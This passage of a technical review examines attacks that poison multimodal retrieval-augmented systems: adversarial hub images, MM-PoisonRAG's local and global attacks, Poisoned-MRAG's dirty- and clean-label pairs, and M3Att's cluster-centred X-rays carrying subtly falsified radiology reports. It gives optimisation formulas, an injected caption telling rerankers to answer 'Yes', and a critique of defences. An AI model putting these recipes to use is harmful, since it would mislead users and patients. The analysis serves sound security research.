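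The objection about additions looks overstated, because an item's correction in the formula depends only on that item and the bank. When a new photograph arrives, the operator only has to compare it once with each query in the bank and check whether it beats the best score so far for any of them. This takes little work with the few thousand queries that Bogolin and colleagues found sufficient for good results. Coverage is the more serious weakness, since an attacker can choose a subject on which the bank has few or no queries. Even a much larger bank would not distinguish a cluster-based hub from a legitimate photograph.

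Universal hubs are also easy to find by counting how often each item appears in search results. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026), which builds on such counts, reports catching 90% of planted hubs with a 0.2% alert budget.

Zhang and colleagues briefly tested recompressing, blurring, flipping or distorting the images as a defense. An attacker who included the same steps while preparing the hub still brought it to first place for 24.6% of captions in ImageBind, compared with 85.1% without the processing. The defense therefore gave real protection, but it also made ordinary searches less accurate, lowering the rate at which the right image came first by an average of 14.1% across their encoders.

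## MM-PoisonRAG: poisoned images for text questions

The hub experiments tested only retrieval. Ha and colleagues also tested how poisoned images affect the generated answer, in a system where users ask questions in text and the retriever searches images. They presented *MM-PoisonRAG* at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026. The paper describes two kinds of attack. A local attack makes the system give a false answer, chosen by the attacker, to one question. A global attack uses one or a few images to ruin the answers to every question.

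### The system and the four attacks

CLIP ranks the entries by their images alone, and the captions are used only at later stages. In the simplest setup, the top-ranked entries go straight to the generator. In the others, a reranker first sorts a shortlist of five, using either the images alone or the images with their captions.

The questions come from two benchmarks, MultimodalQA and WebQA. The generator receives one entry for each MultimodalQA question and two for each WebQA question.

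Ha and colleagues call the local version LPA (localized poisoning attack) and the global version GPA (globalized poisoning attack). The suffix BB stands for black-box. The other suffixes list the components whose parameters the attacker has: the retriever (Rt), the reranker (Rr) and the generator (Gen).

| Attack | Parameters the attacker has | Poisoned entries | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPA-BB | None | One per question | A chosen false answer |
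| LPA-Rt | Retriever | One per question | A chosen false answer |
| GPA-Rt | Retriever | Five for all questions | Useless answers |
| GPA-RtRrGen | Retriever, reranker and generator | One for all questions | Useless answers |

Even the black-box attacker has to know the target question in advance. (*Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) studies an attacker who does not.)

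### A false answer to one question

Ha and colleagues illustrate the local attack with a question about the colour of a dress. Suppose the dress is blue and the attacker wants the system to answer "red".

The attacker first has a language model write a caption that describes the dress as red. An image generator then makes a picture to match the caption, and the attacker adds the pair to the knowledge base. LPA-BB ends there, without the attacker measuring how the picture will rank. The question mentions a dress without giving its colour, so a picture of a red dress may match it about as well as a picture of a blue one.

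LPA-Rt adds a step to improve the ranking. With CLIP's parameters, the attacker adjusts the pixels repeatedly to raise the picture's similarity to the question $Q$:

$$I^{(t+1)}=\Pi_{\epsilon}\Big(I^{(t)}+\alpha\,\nabla_{I}\cos\big(f_I(I^{(t)}),\,f_T(Q)\big)\Big)$$

Here $f_I$ and $f_T$ are CLIP's image and text encoders, and $\alpha$ is the size of each step. $\Pi_\epsilon$ trims any change that exceeds the perturbation budget, so the final picture still shows a red dress. The procedure resembles the one for adversarial hubs, but it targets a single question instead of the centre of many.

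This formula does not include the false answer. The attacker changes the pixels only to meet the retrieval condition, and relies on the visible picture and the caption to meet the generation condition.

When someone asks about the dress, the doctored picture ranks at or near the top. The reranker is unlikely to reject it, because the picture and the caption are both about the dress in the question. The generator then receives a picture of a red dress and a caption that describes the dress as red. If it receives no other entry, "red" is the sensible answer.

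### One image against every question

A global attacker doesn't need a believable picture. GPA-Rt starts from random noise and raises the image's total similarity to all the questions $Q_1,\dots,Q_d$:

$$\max_{I}\ \mathcal{L}_{Rt},\qquad \mathcal{L}_{Rt}=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\cos\big(f_I(I),\,f_T(Q_i)\big)$$

This amounts to the centroid method for hubs, without a limit on how strange the image may look. The attacker cannot compute how the reranker will respond, so they write a caption that says the entry is always relevant and instructs the model to answer "Yes". The reranker sorts entries by the probability of "Yes".

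GPA-RtRrGen optimises the image against all three components at once:

$$\max_{I}\ \big(w_1\,\mathcal{L}_{Rt}+w_2\,\mathcal{L}_{Rr}+w_3\,\mathcal{L}_{Gen}\big),\qquad w_1+w_2+w_3=1$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{Rr}=\sum_{i}\log P(\text{Yes}\mid Q_i,I,T),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{Gen}=\sum_{i}\log P(\text{sorry}\mid Q_i,I,T,X_i)$$

$T$ is the caption and $X_i$ is the rest of the context for question $i$. The first term gets the image onto the retriever's shortlist, the second gets it past the reranker, and the third pushes the generator towards a useless reply such as "sorry". The weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ balance these goals, since a pixel change that helps with one may hurt another.

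The third term is the main difference between this attack and a hub, which can only crowd out good evidence. This image may also stop the generator from using good evidence retrieved with it.

### The questions in the test

Ha and colleagues kept only questions that the models failed to answer without retrieval, which left 125 from MultimodalQA and 1,261 from WebQA. *Hidden in the Metadata* (Edemacu and Shokri, 2026) used 230 and 2,511 questions from the same benchmarks without this filter, so the filter appears to remove about half of each set.

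The filter is useful because a correct answer is not evidence about retrieval if the model already knows that the dress is blue. But it also means that the attacks are tested only on questions the generator can't reliably answer on its own, which probably raises their success rates. Later evidence suggests that the effect is moderate. In *Vis-Poison*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) edited photographs to show false answers and gave them to six generators. The generators adopted the false answer for 76.4% of hard questions and 63.3% of easy ones. A question counted as easy if two other models had answered it correctly without help.

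The MultimodalQA sample is also small, with only 125 questions, so a measured rate near 57% has a 95% margin of error of about 9 percentage points. The margin for WebQA is about 2 points.

### When genuine evidence stays in the context

LPA-Rt produced very different results on the two benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Entries given to the generator | Poisoned entry retrieved | Attacker's answer given | Attacker's answer, per retrieved entry |
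|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultimodalQA | 1 | 88.8% | 56.8% | 64% |
| WebQA | 2 | 99.8% | 23.0% | 23% |

The last column divides the final success rate by the retrieval rate. On MultimodalQA, the retriever returned the poisoned entry for 111 of the 125 questions, and the generator gave the attacker's answer to 71. On WebQA, the retriever almost always returned the poisoned entry, but the generator gave the attacker's answer to fewer than a quarter of the questions.

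The second entry in the WebQA context explains much of this. As in the café example, a single poisoned entry can take only one of the two places, so the generator may receive the blue dress alongside the red one and answer "blue", hedge, or say something else. This makes the generation condition harder for the attacker to meet. But the second place makes the retrieval condition easier to meet, because the poisoned picture can rank second and still reach the generator.

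However, Ha and colleagues changed both the questions and the number of entries, and the generators may rely less on retrieved images when answering WebQA questions. Edemacu and Shokri's results without an attack suggest this. They ran LLaVA, an open multimodal model, with several retrievers, including SigLIP, which rarely found the right image, and CLIP, which often did.

| Benchmark | Right image retrieved, SigLIP | Right image retrieved, CLIP | LLaVA correct, SigLIP | LLaVA correct, CLIP |
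|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultimodalQA | 15.2% | 96.5% | 37.8% | 59.6% |
| WebQA | 15.7% | 66.1% | 34.0% | 38.3% |

On MultimodalQA, each extra 10 points of correct retrieval raised accuracy by about 2.7 points. On WebQA, the gain was only about 0.9 points. If the right picture changes so few WebQA answers, a false picture may have less influence there as well, with or without a genuine one beside it. (The comparison is rough, because it includes questions that LLaVA could answer from memory, and exact-match scoring can mark a correct answer wrong for its wording.)

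Liang, Chen and colleagues ran a cleaner test on their own attack, holding the questions fixed and varying only the number of entries. On 180 questions for which the poisoned image ranked first, the generators gave the attacker's answer 70.6% of the time when they received that image alone and 63.1% when they received the top three. This drop is much smaller than the one between MultimodalQA and WebQA.

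The two findings are compatible. The additional pictures in *Vis-Poison* came from a general photo collection. They diluted the false evidence, but few of them can have contradicted it by showing the right answer. In WebQA, the second entry may be the genuine photograph. Sending the generator more entries therefore seems to help mainly when at least one of them contains the right answer. An attacker can prevent this by adding a second or third poisoned picture.

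### The claim of 0% accuracy

The abstract of *MM-PoisonRAG* states that the global attack reduces generation "to 0% accuracy with just one poisoned content". That is the worst case across datasets and configurations, where accuracy after GPA-RtRrGen ranged from 0.0% to 23.2%.

At the upper end, the system still answered nearly a quarter of the questions correctly. Since the models fail these questions without retrieval, most of those correct answers presumably came from genuine entries that the generator still received and used.

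The filter on the questions matters even more for the lowest accuracies. A system that retrieves nothing useful should score close to 0% on questions that its generator cannot answer alone. If the generator receives only one entry, an irrelevant picture is enough to produce this result. An accuracy of 0% therefore shows that the system lost the whole benefit of retrieval. The "sorry" objective is designed to make the generator fail even questions it could otherwise answer from memory, but this result doesn't show that the image would do so.

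Using a single image also requires more access, since the attacker needs the parameters of all three models. GPA-Rt needs only the retriever's parameters, but it uses five entries, which is also the length of the shortlist that the reranker receives. This makes the two global attacks hard to compare. The table shows what each number of entries can achieve if the retriever ranks all the poisoned entries at the top.

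| Stage | One poisoned entry | Five poisoned entries |
|---|---|---|
| Reranker's shortlist | One poisoned, four genuine | Five poisoned |
| MultimodalQA context | Poisoned only if the reranker prefers it | Poisoned whatever the reranker prefers |
| WebQA context | At most one of two poisoned | Both poisoned |

An attacker who fills the shortlist with poisoned entries does not need to deceive the reranker, because it can only choose among those entries. GPA-Rt could therefore match or beat GPA-RtRrGen simply by inserting more entries. Measuring the benefit of access to the reranker and generator would require running both attacks with the same number of entries.

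The five-entry attack is probably the more realistic threat to an operator, because uploading five entries is much easier than obtaining the parameters of a company's generator. The operator can find either attack as easily as universal hubs, by counting how often each image appears in search results.

### Other retrievers

The local attack also worked on retrievers other than CLIP, including OpenCLIP and SigLIP, without any new optimisation of the images.

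This seems surprising given the hub experiments, where images transferred well only between closely related encoders. The difference may be due to what the pictures show. A hub has no visible connection with most of the queries it attracts, so it depends entirely on its pixel pattern. The picture of the red dress shows the right subject, so any competent encoder should place it somewhere near a question about the dress, even if the pixel pattern has no effect on that encoder.

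So the local attack's success on another retriever is only partly evidence that pixel patterns transfer. LPA-BB is the natural control because it uses no pixel optimisation. Any advantage LPA-Rt has over LPA-BB on the same unfamiliar retriever would come from the pattern. The distinction matters little to a victim, since the false picture reaches the generator either way, but it matters for defence because recompressing or blurring an image can damage a pixel pattern without removing visible content such as a red dress.

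A weak retriever can also make transfer look better than it is, because a poisoned picture has less competition when the genuine one ranks badly. The SigLIP figures from Edemacu and Shokri raise this concern, but SigLIP itself may not be to blame. In *Vis-Poison*, which used WebQA questions and a knowledge base of 30,000 photographs, a large SigLIP model ranked the edited image first for 76.75% of questions, compared with 66.75% for a smaller CLIP model. Edemacu and Shokri's very low rates may therefore reflect how they set up the model, and may not apply to Ha and colleagues' retriever.

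### Checks that failed to stop the attacks

Ha and colleagues tried several defences, including paraphrasing, which rewords the user's question before retrieval so that an entry optimised for the original wording might no longer match. Paraphrasing did not stop the attacks. A reworded question about the dress still has nearly the same meaning, so its embedding should stay close to that of the original, and the picture still shows a dress. The global image is aimed at the questions as a group, so the wording of any single question matters even less.

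Another check looked for entries whose image and caption disagree, but it detected 0% of the poisoned entries. The local attack evades this check because the attacker generates the image from the false caption, so the two agree. A photograph from the web may well match its caption less closely, because people often write about the occasion or the photographer instead of what is visible. This kind of check can catch an attacker who puts a false caption on an unrelated picture, but it cannot determine that the real dress is blue.

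A detector that combined several signs of anomaly did slightly better, catching 3.2% to 10.4% of the poisoned entries. If the test used one poisoned entry for each of the 125 MultimodalQA questions, that is 4 to 13 entries.

*MM-PoisonRAG* concludes in its abstract that both kinds of attack "bypass existing defenses". This is too broad, because none of the checks described here compares an entry with outside facts. Liang, Chen and colleagues passed the text of poisoned entries through a commercial filter for malicious instructions, then had a language model check the claims against the web. This procedure frequently blocked the *MM-PoisonRAG* entries, because the caption states the false claim openly. The global attack's caption, which tells the model to answer "Yes", looks at least as easy to detect. The same procedure blocked every sampled entry from another attack that relied on instructions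 in the text.

Fact-checking works best on claims that reliable websites cover, such as who founded a company. The web may have no information about the colour of a dress in one photograph or of a chair from a small seller. An attacker could also try to evade fact-checking by shortening the caption to something harmless and leaving the false answer in the picture, though this would weaken the payload.

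### A false caption without a matching picture

Ha and colleagues tested in an appendix whether an attacker could skip the picture and add only a false caption, as in text-based poisoning. The attack failed because the caption could not lift the entry into the results, so the generator never read it. An attacker on an image-ranked collection therefore has to meet the two conditions separately, unlike in *PoisonedRAG*, where a false passage often met both.

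The finding depends on this design and would not hold in every system. Edemacu and Shokri's retriever also counts the caption in an entry's score, and with that retriever poisoned text succeeds with unaltered images. Even with image-only ranking, an attacker could attach the false caption to a copy of the genuine photograph. The copy would have the same score as the original, so it should often be retrieved. The picture would then contradict the caption, and the outcome would depend on which of them the generator relies on.

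### Newer generators

Ha and colleagues used open models from the LLaVA and Qwen-VL families that are now several generations old. The attack could succeed less often on current systems if newer models are better at detecting conflicting evidence, or more often if they interpret images more accurately and so repeat more of the false information in poisoned ones.

Later work only partly resolves this. Edemacu and Shokri followed the *MM-PoisonRAG* protocol in 2026 but tested only LLaVA and the similarly dated BLIP-2. Liang, Chen and colleagues tested recent generators, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but used their own edited photographs instead of the *MM-PoisonRAG* entries. When the poisoned image was the only evidence, the six generators gave the attacker's answer for 68.1% to 73.1% of questions. These rates are not far from the 64% per retrieved entry for LPA-Rt on MultimodalQA,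 but the comparison is loose because the verification step in *Vis-Poison* had already discarded edited images that failed to support the false answer.

Results differ much more between models in a related setting. *Do Agents Dream of False Memories?* (2026) tested poisoned images in the long-term memory of AI agents, which retrieve records of earlier interactions in much the same way. Once an agent had retrieved a poisoned image, the attack succeeded 89.2% of the time with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash but only 6.0% of the time with Claude Haiku 4.5, although the agents retrieved poisoned images about as often with all three models. A success rate measured on one generator is therefore a poor guide to the rate on another, even with the same retriever and poisoned entries.

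The four attacks also differ in how easily an attacker could use them against newer systems. LPA-BB needs nothing from the generator, so an attacker could try it unchanged against any model. LPA-Rt and GPA-Rt require only a retriever with public parameters, which an operator may well combine with a proprietary generator. GPA-RtRrGen requires gradients from the generator, and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not release the parameters of their leading models. To attack those models, an attacker would have to optimise the image on an open model and hope that its effect on the generator carries over.

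## Poisoned-MRAG and M3Att: poisoned image-text pairs for known and unknown questions

Users can also search with a picture, as when a tourist photographs a building and asks for its name, or a doctor uploads a chest X-ray and asks what it shows. When the retriever compares pictures with pictures, unpoisoned entries have an advantage they lack in text-to-image search, because they lie in the same region of the embedding space as the query and a good match can score very high. This kept universal hubs from ranking first in most image searches.

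An attacker who knows which picture a user will send can add that same picture to the knowledge base, and no legitimate entry can match the user's picture more closely. Poisoned-MRAG assumes the attacker knows the picture, while M3Att, an attack on medical systems, is designed for attackers who don't.

### Poisoned-MRAG as an optimisation problem

In Poisoned-MRAG, each target query consists of a picture and a question, and the attacker wants one particular false answer to it. Liu and colleagues state the goal in much the same form as *PoisonedRAG*, with image-text pairs in place of passages. For $M$ target queries $Q_i$ with false answers $R_i$, the attacker adds a set $\mathcal{P}$ of $N$ pairs per query to the knowledge base $\mathcal{D}$ and tries to solve

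$$\max_{\mathcal{P}}\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbb{I}\big(\mathrm{VLM}(Q_i;\,\mathcal{E}(Q_i;\mathcal{D}\cup\mathcal{P}))=R_i\big),\qquad |\mathcal{P}|=MN$$

VLM stands for vision-language model, a generator that takes both pictures and text as input. The other symbols have the same meaning as before.

As in *PoisonedRAG*, the attacker replaces this problem with the retrieval and generation conditions. The text of each pair contains the user's question and the misleading description that GPT-4o has revised until it produces the false answer. The description is meant to satisfy the generation condition, and the question helps with retrieval because the retriever scores the whole pair.

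A simplified retriever shows how much the picture can contribute. Suppose the encoder represents a pair by adding the embedding of its picture to the embedding of its text. Write $a$ and $b$ for the user's picture and question, and $x$ and $y$ for the picture and text of an entry, each of length one. Before any rescaling, the score is

$$(a+b)\cdot(x+y)=a\cdot x+b\cdot y+a\cdot y+b\cdot x$$

The first term compares two pictures and the second compares two texts. The last two compare a picture with a text, so the modality gap usually keeps them small. If the entry contains the user's own picture, then $x=a$ and the first term is 1, its maximum. A genuine photograph of the same building from another street might reach 0.8 (an invented figure). The genuine entry probably scores lower on the second term too, since an encyclopedia article about a building doesn't repeat the tourist's question.

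### Dirty-label and clean-label pairs

Suppose the tourist's picture shows the town hall, and the attacker wants the system to call it the railway station.

In the dirty-label version, the picture and text don't have to match, so the attacker pairs the tourist's picture with a text that describes the railway station. The attacker needs no access to the retriever, because a copy of a picture has the same embedding as the original in any encoder. But a moderator who knows the town will see that the text is wrong, and a filter that compares pictures with their captions might also detect the mismatch.

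In the clean-label version, the attacker starts from a picture $I'$ that does match the text $T$, here a photograph of the real railway station. The attacker then alters its pixels to bring the pair closer to the query:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathrm{Sim}\big(f(I'+\delta,\,T),\,f(Q)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon$$

When the perturbation budget is small, a person still sees the station in the picture, but the encoder places the picture near the tourist's photograph of the town hall.

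This entry is harder to identify as false. Its description may be true of the picture beside it and become false only when the generator applies it to the town hall, so a fact-checker who examined the entry by itself might find no mistake. However, the attacker needs the retriever's parameters, or a surrogate model similar enough that pictures altered using it also work on the retriever. The altered picture also can't match the query as exactly as a copy does.

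In the clean-label version, the generator could also detect a mismatch, because it receives both the tourist's photograph and a retrieved photograph of a different building.

### Results on InfoSeek

Liu and colleagues tested both versions on InfoSeek and OVEN, two benchmarks of questions about pictures, with 50 target queries from each. The InfoSeek knowledge base held 481,782 image-text pairs. For each target query, the attacker added five pairs, or about one for every 96,000 original pairs.

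When Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, was the generator, the dirty-label attack produced the false answer for 98% of the InfoSeek queries and the clean-label attack did so for 94%. These rates are measured on the final output, so they cover both conditions.

The two rates correspond to 49 and 47 successes in 50 queries, with 95% confidence intervals of about 90% to nearly 100% for the dirty-label attack and about 84% to 98% for the clean-label attack. A difference of two queries is too small to show that one version works better. The clean-label result is more surprising, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost never gave the right answer even though the pictures it received showed something else.

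Both rates are far above those of the local attack in *MM-PoisonRAG*, probably in part because that attack added only one entry per question. Five poisoned pairs can fill a context of up to five entries, leaving the generator with no unpoisoned evidence. The datasets and generators also differ, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of knowing the user's picture.

### Four defences and their costs

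Liu and colleagues also tested four defences: paraphrasing the question, removing duplicates, restructuring retrieval, and purifying the images. They conclude that all four have limited effectiveness and involve trade-offs. The way the poisoned pairs are constructed helps explain why.

In the simplified retriever above, paraphrasing lowers only the term $b\cdot y$, and only slightly if the meaning stays the same. The image is unchanged, so the dirty-label copy still matches it perfectly. Paraphrasing also requires an extra language model call for every query, and a poor paraphrase can make retrieval of legitimate entries worse.

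An operator can remove duplicates to counter an attacker who adds the same picture five times, but if the check compares exact files, the attacker can evade it by changing one pixel in each copy. A looser comparison can catch near-copies, but it will also delete legitimate entries, such as two articles illustrated with the same photograph. Even when duplicate removal works, one poisoned pair can remain. That pair still ranks first, though legitimate entries may fill the other places.

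The third defence, which Liu and colleagues call structure-driven mitigation, changes how the system searches instead of cleaning what it stores. For instance, the system could compare only pictures or only texts, but neither choice removes the problem. A search by picture alone gives the dirty-label copy a perfect score, and a search by text alone favours an entry that repeats the question. Searching by only one also discards useful information, since a question such as "Who designed this?" means almost nothing without its picture.

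Purification processes images to remove adversarial pixel patterns, so it can weaken the clean-label attack, but the dirty-label attack has no such pattern to remove. Purification also alters every image, including unpoisoned ones, and can blur details that the retriever needs. Similar processing made ordinary searches less accurate in the hub experiments.

None of these defences checks whether the text is true of the user's picture. Checking this would require other evidence about the picture, which is what the retrieval was meant to provide.

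### When the attacker has to guess the picture

The results for Poisoned-MRAG assume that the attacker knows the user's picture and question. How realistic this is depends on where the picture comes from. Shoppers may send a photograph copied from the seller's page, and many people may ask about the same painting, album cover or viral image. An attacker can obtain any of these, but can't obtain a tourist's photograph before the tourist takes it.

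An attacker could use someone else's photograph of the same building. It may well be closer to the tourist's photograph than most legitimate entries are, but it is no longer guaranteed to rank first, since a legitimate photograph from a better angle can rank higher. The question is easier to guess than the photograph, because most people who photograph a building ask similar questions. The success rates of 94% and 98% therefore apply to queries the attacker has correctly predicted, and the rate over all users could be far lower.

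Two other attacks partly relax the assumption. *PoisonedEye* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, manipulates the answer to a known query with a single poisoned pair, which suggests that filling the context with five pairs isn't always necessary. A variant extends the effect to a whole class of queries. If the class were photographs of town halls, for example, the attacker would no longer need the tourist's exact picture, but would still have to choose the subject in advance.

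*Spa-VLM* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also targets a class of pictures and questions. The attack adds five malicious images and texts per target question, with reported success rates above 80% in knowledge bases of 100,000 and 2 million entries. These results suggest that size alone offers little protection.

Attacks on a class of queries work for the same reason as hubs for one subject. The class must be narrow enough that one false answer fits every query in it.

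### Why chest X-rays are a crowded target

*Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, by Peiru Yang and colleagues, describes an attack that doesn't require the attacker to know any queries, or even their subject within the field. In the system it studies, a user submits a medical image, and the retriever searches earlier cases for similar images, each paired with a text such as a radiologist's report. The generator uses the closest cases to answer a question, write a new report or classify the submitted image.

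Only the images affect the ranking, so an attacker can use the image to get the pair retrieved and the report to carry the payload, much as *MM-PoisonRAG* does with captions.

Chest X-rays make retrieval difficult for this attacker. Hospitals take them in standard positions, and people's anatomy is roughly the same. Their embeddings therefore form tight clusters, and any new X-ray has many unpoisoned neighbours at nearly the same distance. In the café example, a poisoned photograph that scored slightly below the best would still have come second. With X-rays, a hundred unpoisoned images might score within 0.01 of the best, so a poisoned entry that scored 0.01 below it could drop out of the top hundred.

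A few ordinary poisoned entries would achieve little. If 1% of the collection is poisoned and the poisoned X-rays are no closer to a typical query than the clean ones, a poisoned entry will come first for about 1% of queries and appear among the top five for about 5%. The attacker could add many more, but a large batch of new cases would be easier to notice.

### Forty targets in place of one

The clusters that cause this difficulty also help the attacker, because if most X-rays fall into a limited number of groups, an entry placed in the middle of each group can be retrieved for queries the attacker has never seen. Yang and colleagues turn this into a three-step procedure.

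First, the attacker obtains a reference set of images from the same kind of collection. A standard algorithm sorts their embeddings into 40 clusters. For each cluster $c$, the attacker takes the 50 images nearest the centre and averages their embeddings:

$$\mu_c=\frac{1}{50}\sum_{j=1}^{50}f(x_{c,j})$$

Second, the attacker chooses a real medical image to alter. The attacker takes several candidates that already lie close to $\mu_c$ from a separate pool, adjusts each for 10 steps, and keeps the one that responds best.

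Third, the attacker adjusts that image for 500 steps:

$$x^{(i+1)}=\Pi_{\epsilon}\Big(x^{(i)}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\cos(f(x^{(i)}),\mu_c)\big)\Big)$$

Each step moves every pixel by $\alpha=1/255$ in the direction that increases the similarity, and $\Pi_\epsilon$ keeps the total change within $\epsilon=16/255$, the same limit as for the adversarial hubs. The attacker adds one image per cluster, 40 in all, which was less than 1% of the collection in every test.

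This is the centroid method for hubs, with 40 local centres replacing one universal centre. Local centres matter because image-to-image search gives unpoisoned matches high scores. If pairs of X-rays in a cluster have an average similarity of 0.90, the square-root rule gives them an average similarity to the centre of about 0.95. The centre scores higher than a typical neighbour, but the X-ray most similar to a patient's might score 0.96. An entry at the centre should therefore make the shortlist more often than it ranks first.

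### How often the poisoned X-rays came up

Yang and colleagues tested the attack on five datasets. IU-XRay and MIMIC-CXR contain chest X-rays with radiologists' reports, while CRC100k, MHIST and PCam contain microscope images of tissue. The retrievers were CLIP, SigLIP and BGE-VL, another encoder for images and text. They built each knowledge base from the dataset's training portion and took the queries from its test portion, so no query image was already in the collection.

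On IU-XRay with CLIP, a poisoned entry ranked first for 32.56% of queries. At least one was in the top three for 60.69% and in the top five for 75.87%. Each rate is well over ten times what the same number of randomly ranked entries would achieve. The results are consistent with the expectation that central images reach the top few results more easily than first place.

In one illustration, altering a single X-ray raised the share of queries that returned it in the top five from 0.01% to 5%. Forty such images are needed to cover most of the collection. When the poisoned share reached 8%, the top-five rate approached 100%. Larger perturbation budgets and more clusters also helped, up to a point.

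The main experiments give the attacker two kinds of access. The white-box attacker computes the gradient in the formula above directly. The black-box attacker estimates it by nudging the image in $m$ random directions $u_j$ and measuring the similarity $L$ each time:

$$\nabla_x L\approx\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{L(x+\sigma u_j)-L(x-\sigma u_j)}{2\sigma}\,u_j$$

Each direction gets a positive weight if it raises the similarity and a negative weight if it lowers it. Preparing one image this way takes about 4.4 minutes, so all 40 take about three hours on one machine.

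Yang and colleagues found that black-box attacks achieved retrieval rates comparable to white-box attacks across the retrievers. But in the hub experiments, trial and error against a hidden encoder seldom made the hub the top result. This may be because a hub starts as an unrelated picture and has to cross the modality gap, while an M3Att image starts close to its target, in the same modality.

"Black-box" is a generous label, though, because the estimate requires a numerical similarity for every slightly altered image, and the user of a medical assistant sees only its answer. Yang and colleagues themselves rule out access to the retriever's output. The attacker would need another way to query the same encoder, such as a commercial service that returns embeddings. If the operator uses a public encoder such as CLIP, the attacker can download it and doesn't need the estimate.

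The reference set also helps the attacker. Yang and colleagues argue that an attacker could gather one by questioning the system until it reveals enough of its stored cases. In the experiments, the reference images and the queries came from the same dataset. A hospital with different machines or patients might have clusters in different places. Universal hubs lost much of their effect when the attacker's sample queries came from another dataset.

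### Why the false reports contain small errors

Once the X-ray is retrieved, its report still has to mislead the generator. Large models learn a good deal of medicine in training, so the generator may ignore or correct a report that names a disease that plainly doesn't fit the image. If the change to the report is too slight, the answer stays the same. Yang and colleagues therefore look for errors on points where doctors could reasonably disagree.

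They use GPT-5 to rewrite real reports in three ways:

| Change | Example that hides a problem | Example that raises a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | "Massive" becomes "moderate" | "Unremarkable" becomes "suspicious density" |
| Recommendation | "Immediate CT" becomes "follow-up in 6 months" | The report adds "cannot rule out malignancy" |
| Diagnosis | Viral pneumonia becomes pulmonary edema (fluid in the lungs) | – |

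The third change swaps one disease for another that looks similar on the image and is about as common. The new diagnosis then reads as a second opinion, and the generator's own knowledge is unlikely to contradict it. In one rewritten report, "Normal heart size" became "Mild cardiomegaly", an enlarged heart. The rest of the report stayed almost the same and still accurately described a broken catheter.

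The argument that small errors work better than blatant ones is plausible, but the experiments don't test it directly. Yang and colleagues removed each half of the attack in turn. When they kept the altered images but restored the original reports, the generators' performance clearly recovered, so the false text does damage beyond crowding out better cases. Performance also recovered when they kept the false reports but restored the original images. Testing the argument would take a third comparison that pairs the same altered images with obviously wrong reports.

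LLaVA-Med, the only medically specialised model of the five, lost the most factual accuracy when writing IU-XRay reports with SigLIP as the retriever. Its score fell from 84.8% to 68.4%, while the other four lost between 3 and 6 percentage points. This result fits poorly with the idea that medical knowledge protects a generator. However, LLaVA-Med is also an older open model, so its specialisation may not be the reason for the larger drop.

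### Effects on diagnosis and report writing

The five generators were GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and LLaVA-Med. Each received only the top-ranked case. Across the main tests, the attack reduced performance by an average of 8.78% compared with clean retrieval.

The table gives the results for GPT-5. The first three columns of figures can be compared directly because they all use the same retriever, SigLIP. The last column comes from the main test and covers only queries for which the retriever returned a poisoned case.

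| Task and dataset | No retrieval | Clean retrieval | Under attack | Poisoned case retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions, IU-XRay | 88.3% | 91.8% | 91.0% | 87.4% |
| Yes/no questions, MIMIC-CXR | 61.3% | 77.8% | 71.7% | 50.0% |
| Multiple choice, IU-XRay | 84.4% | 97.2% | 93.0% | 76.3% |
| Multiple choice, MIMIC-CXR | 74.7% | 81.0% | 73.0% | 44.4% |
| Report accuracy, IU-XRay | 61.1% | 84.8% | 81.7% | 69.4% |
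| Report accuracy, MIMIC-CXR | 33.3% | 54.9% | 49.0% | 27.8% |
| Report completeness, IU-XRay | 50.6% | 77.1% | 72.8% | 55.6% |
| Report completeness, MIMIC-CXR | 34.4% | 56.9% | 50.3% | 26.7% |
| Tissue classification, MHIST | 31.4% | 67.0% | 55.4% | 30.0% |

The scores for questions and classification are not ordinary accuracies. Yang and colleagues rescale them so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 100%:

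$$\text{score}=\frac{p-g}{1-g}$$

Here $p$ is the ordinary accuracy and $g$ is the accuracy of guessing. Results worse than guessing also score 0. For a yes/no question, $g$ is 0.5, so the fall from 77.8% to 50.0% on MIMIC-CXR means ordinary accuracy fell from about 89% to 75%. A panel of three language models scored each new report by comparing it with the radiologist's original. On a sample of 100 reports, the panel's scores correlated at 0.85 with those of two volunteers with doctoral-level medical training.

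The averages under attack look mild because most queries never retrieve a poisoned case. If a share $h$ of queries does, the score under attack should be a mixture of the second and fourth columns:

$$s_{\text{attack}}=(1-h)\,s_{\text{clean}}+h\,s_{\text{poisoned}}$$

For the multiple-choice questions on MIMIC-CXR, this gives $h=(81.0-73.0)/(81.0-44.4)\approx0.22$. All eight chest X-ray rows give values between 0.20 and 0.22. This estimate assumes that a poisoned case does equal harm in both tests, but it suggests that answers became much worse for about one patient in five and were unaffected for the rest. A hospital may find this harder to notice than a small decline for everyone.

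On MIMIC-CXR, GPT-5 did worse with a poisoned case than with no retrieval at all, so the false report overrode some of what the model could get right without it. On IU-XRay, reports generated with a poisoned case were still more accurate than those generated without any case (69.4% against 61.1%). Subtle alterations help a poisoned report pass as genuine, but they also limit the damage, because most of the report remains true and it still gives the generator an example of what such reports normally cover.

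These tests compare M3Att with only one other attack. Yang and colleagues adapted LIAR, an earlier method for text collections, by optimising a string of words to match the centre of each image cluster. This is a weak baseline because the string has to cross the modality gap, which an M3Att image doesn't. M3Att did more damage in most comparisons, but often by only a few points. Yang and colleagues state that attacks built for known queries lose much of their effect when the queries are unknown, but they didn't run Poisoned-MRAG in their setting to measure the loss.

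Poisoned-MRAG lets an attacker choose a question and the answer the system will give to it, while M3Att makes answers worse in general. An attacker using M3Att can't choose which patient receives a false diagnosis or what that diagnosis is.

### Filters and human readers

Yang and colleagues tried seven filters on the IU-XRay collection with CLIP. The figures show how often at least one poisoned entry was retrieved.

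| Filter | Top result | Top three | Top five |
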